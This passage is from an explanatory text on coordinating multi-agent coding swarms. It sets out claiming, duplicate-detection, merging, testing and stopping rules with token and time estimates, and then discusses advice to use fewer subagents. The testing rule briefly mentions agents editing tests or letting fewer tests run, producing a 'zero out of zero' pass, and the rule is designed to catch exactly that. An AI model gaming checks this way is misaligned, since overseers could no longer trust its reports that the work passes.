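An invented example shows how the rules might work together and how many tokens and how much time they would take. A program has 60 failing tests caused by 40 bugs, so 20 of the tests fail because of a bug that another test also reveals. Repairing one bug takes an agent 100,000 tokens and 20 minutes. A single agent would need 4 million tokens and 800 minutes to repair them all, because it can rerun the tests after each repair and skip any that now pass.

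Ten agents follow these rules:

1. **Claiming.** A program gives each failing test to at most one agent. Before it can claim a test, the agent has to read its new messages and a short shared plan. A claim expires after 30 minutes without progress, so a stuck agent can't block the test forever.
2. **Detecting duplicates.** Before editing anything, the agent records the file and function where the failure begins. If this matches another agent's record, it drops the test and claims a different one.
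3. **Merging.** Each agent works on its own copy of the code. When it finishes, a program checks whether the test still fails in the latest version, and discards the repair if somebody else has already fixed the bug. Other repairs join a queue.
4. **Testing.** An agent that did not write the repair reviews it. The program then runs all the tests, and rejects the repair if the agent has edited a test or if fewer tests run than before. This would catch the "zero out of zero" result.
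5. **Stopping.** The swarm stops when every test passes and the queue is empty, when it has used 8 million tokens, or when an hour passes without a successful repair. One agent then lists any unsolved problems for a person.

Suppose the duplicate rule catches 16 of the 20 extra symptoms after agents have used 10,000 tokens on each, and agents repair the four it misses in full. Suppose also that four repairs conflict with other changes and reviewers reject five.

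| Rule | Extra work | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming | 60 claims at 3,000 tokens | 0.18 million |
| Detecting duplicates | 60 records at 1,000, 16 dropped tests at 10,000, and 4 repeated repairs at 100,000 | 0.62 million |
| Merging | 4 conflicts at 25,000 | 0.10 million |
| Testing | 40 reviews at 20,000, and 5 corrections at 60,000 | 1.10 million |
| Stopping | One final report | 0.02 million |
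| Total | | 2.02 million |

The swarm uses about 6 million tokens, 50% more than the single agent. Review accounts for more than half of the extra tokens, but they aren't purely due to teamwork, since a careful developer might have a second agent review a single agent's repairs too. Without the duplicate rule, handling the 20 extra symptoms could have taken up to 2 million tokens instead of 0.62 million.

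If the work spreads evenly, ten agents can produce these tokens in about 120 minutes. But each full test run takes five minutes, so testing 40 repairs one after another would take 200 minutes. The merge queue is the bottleneck, and adding agents would only lengthen the queue. If the program tests repairs in groups of four, the ten runs take 50 minutes, plus time to split and retest any group that fails. At a much larger scale, even group testing may be too strict, which is why Lin tolerated a low rate of errors in Cursor's browser.

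The design also depends on having many separate bugs. If one bug caused all 60 failures, nine agents would drop their claims and have nothing to do.

### Using fewer agents

The simplest way to avoid coordination overhead is to remove agents. In October 2026, Anthropic, whose own products can run subagents, recommended this for many business systems in *Building agents*. As Cornelißen summarises the advice in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), companies often copy their organisation chart, with one subagent for invoices, another for shipping and another for returns, each built by a different department. The subagents overlap, details get lost in handoffs, and departments add conflicting rules to the same prompt. Each department also tests only its own part, so nobody measures the overall result.

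Anthropic suggests replacing such subagents with one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. An agent handling a return would load the returns policy but not the shipping rules. Its context window fills more slowly, so there is less need for a team. In Anthropic's customer projects, this kind of agent often worked better than either a team or a single agent with a huge prompt, and it was usually cheaper and faster. One customer measured it as about twice as fast as their earlier multi-agent system. These are reports from unnamed customers rather than controlled tests, but they are consistent with the experiments in which a team added little to a capable single agent.

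Anthropic still recommends subagents for side tasks that don't need the full context of a project. One example in its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* is finding out how an existing service handles logins while the main agent builds a new feature. The subagent can read dozens of files and return a short answer, which keeps the files' contents out of the main agent's context window. Little gets lost in the handoff because the main agent needs only the answer.

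The right number of agents can also change with the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues present their threshold for adding agents as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. A developer can check which rules and agents still help by removing one at a time and rerunning a sample of real tasks with the same token budget.

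For the codebase with 40 bugs, the choice between ten agents and one depends mainly on the deadline. Ten agents could finish in an afternoon. If nobody needs the repairs until the next day, one agent can do them in a little over 13 hours using two-thirds of the tokens, or in 17 hours with the same reviews.
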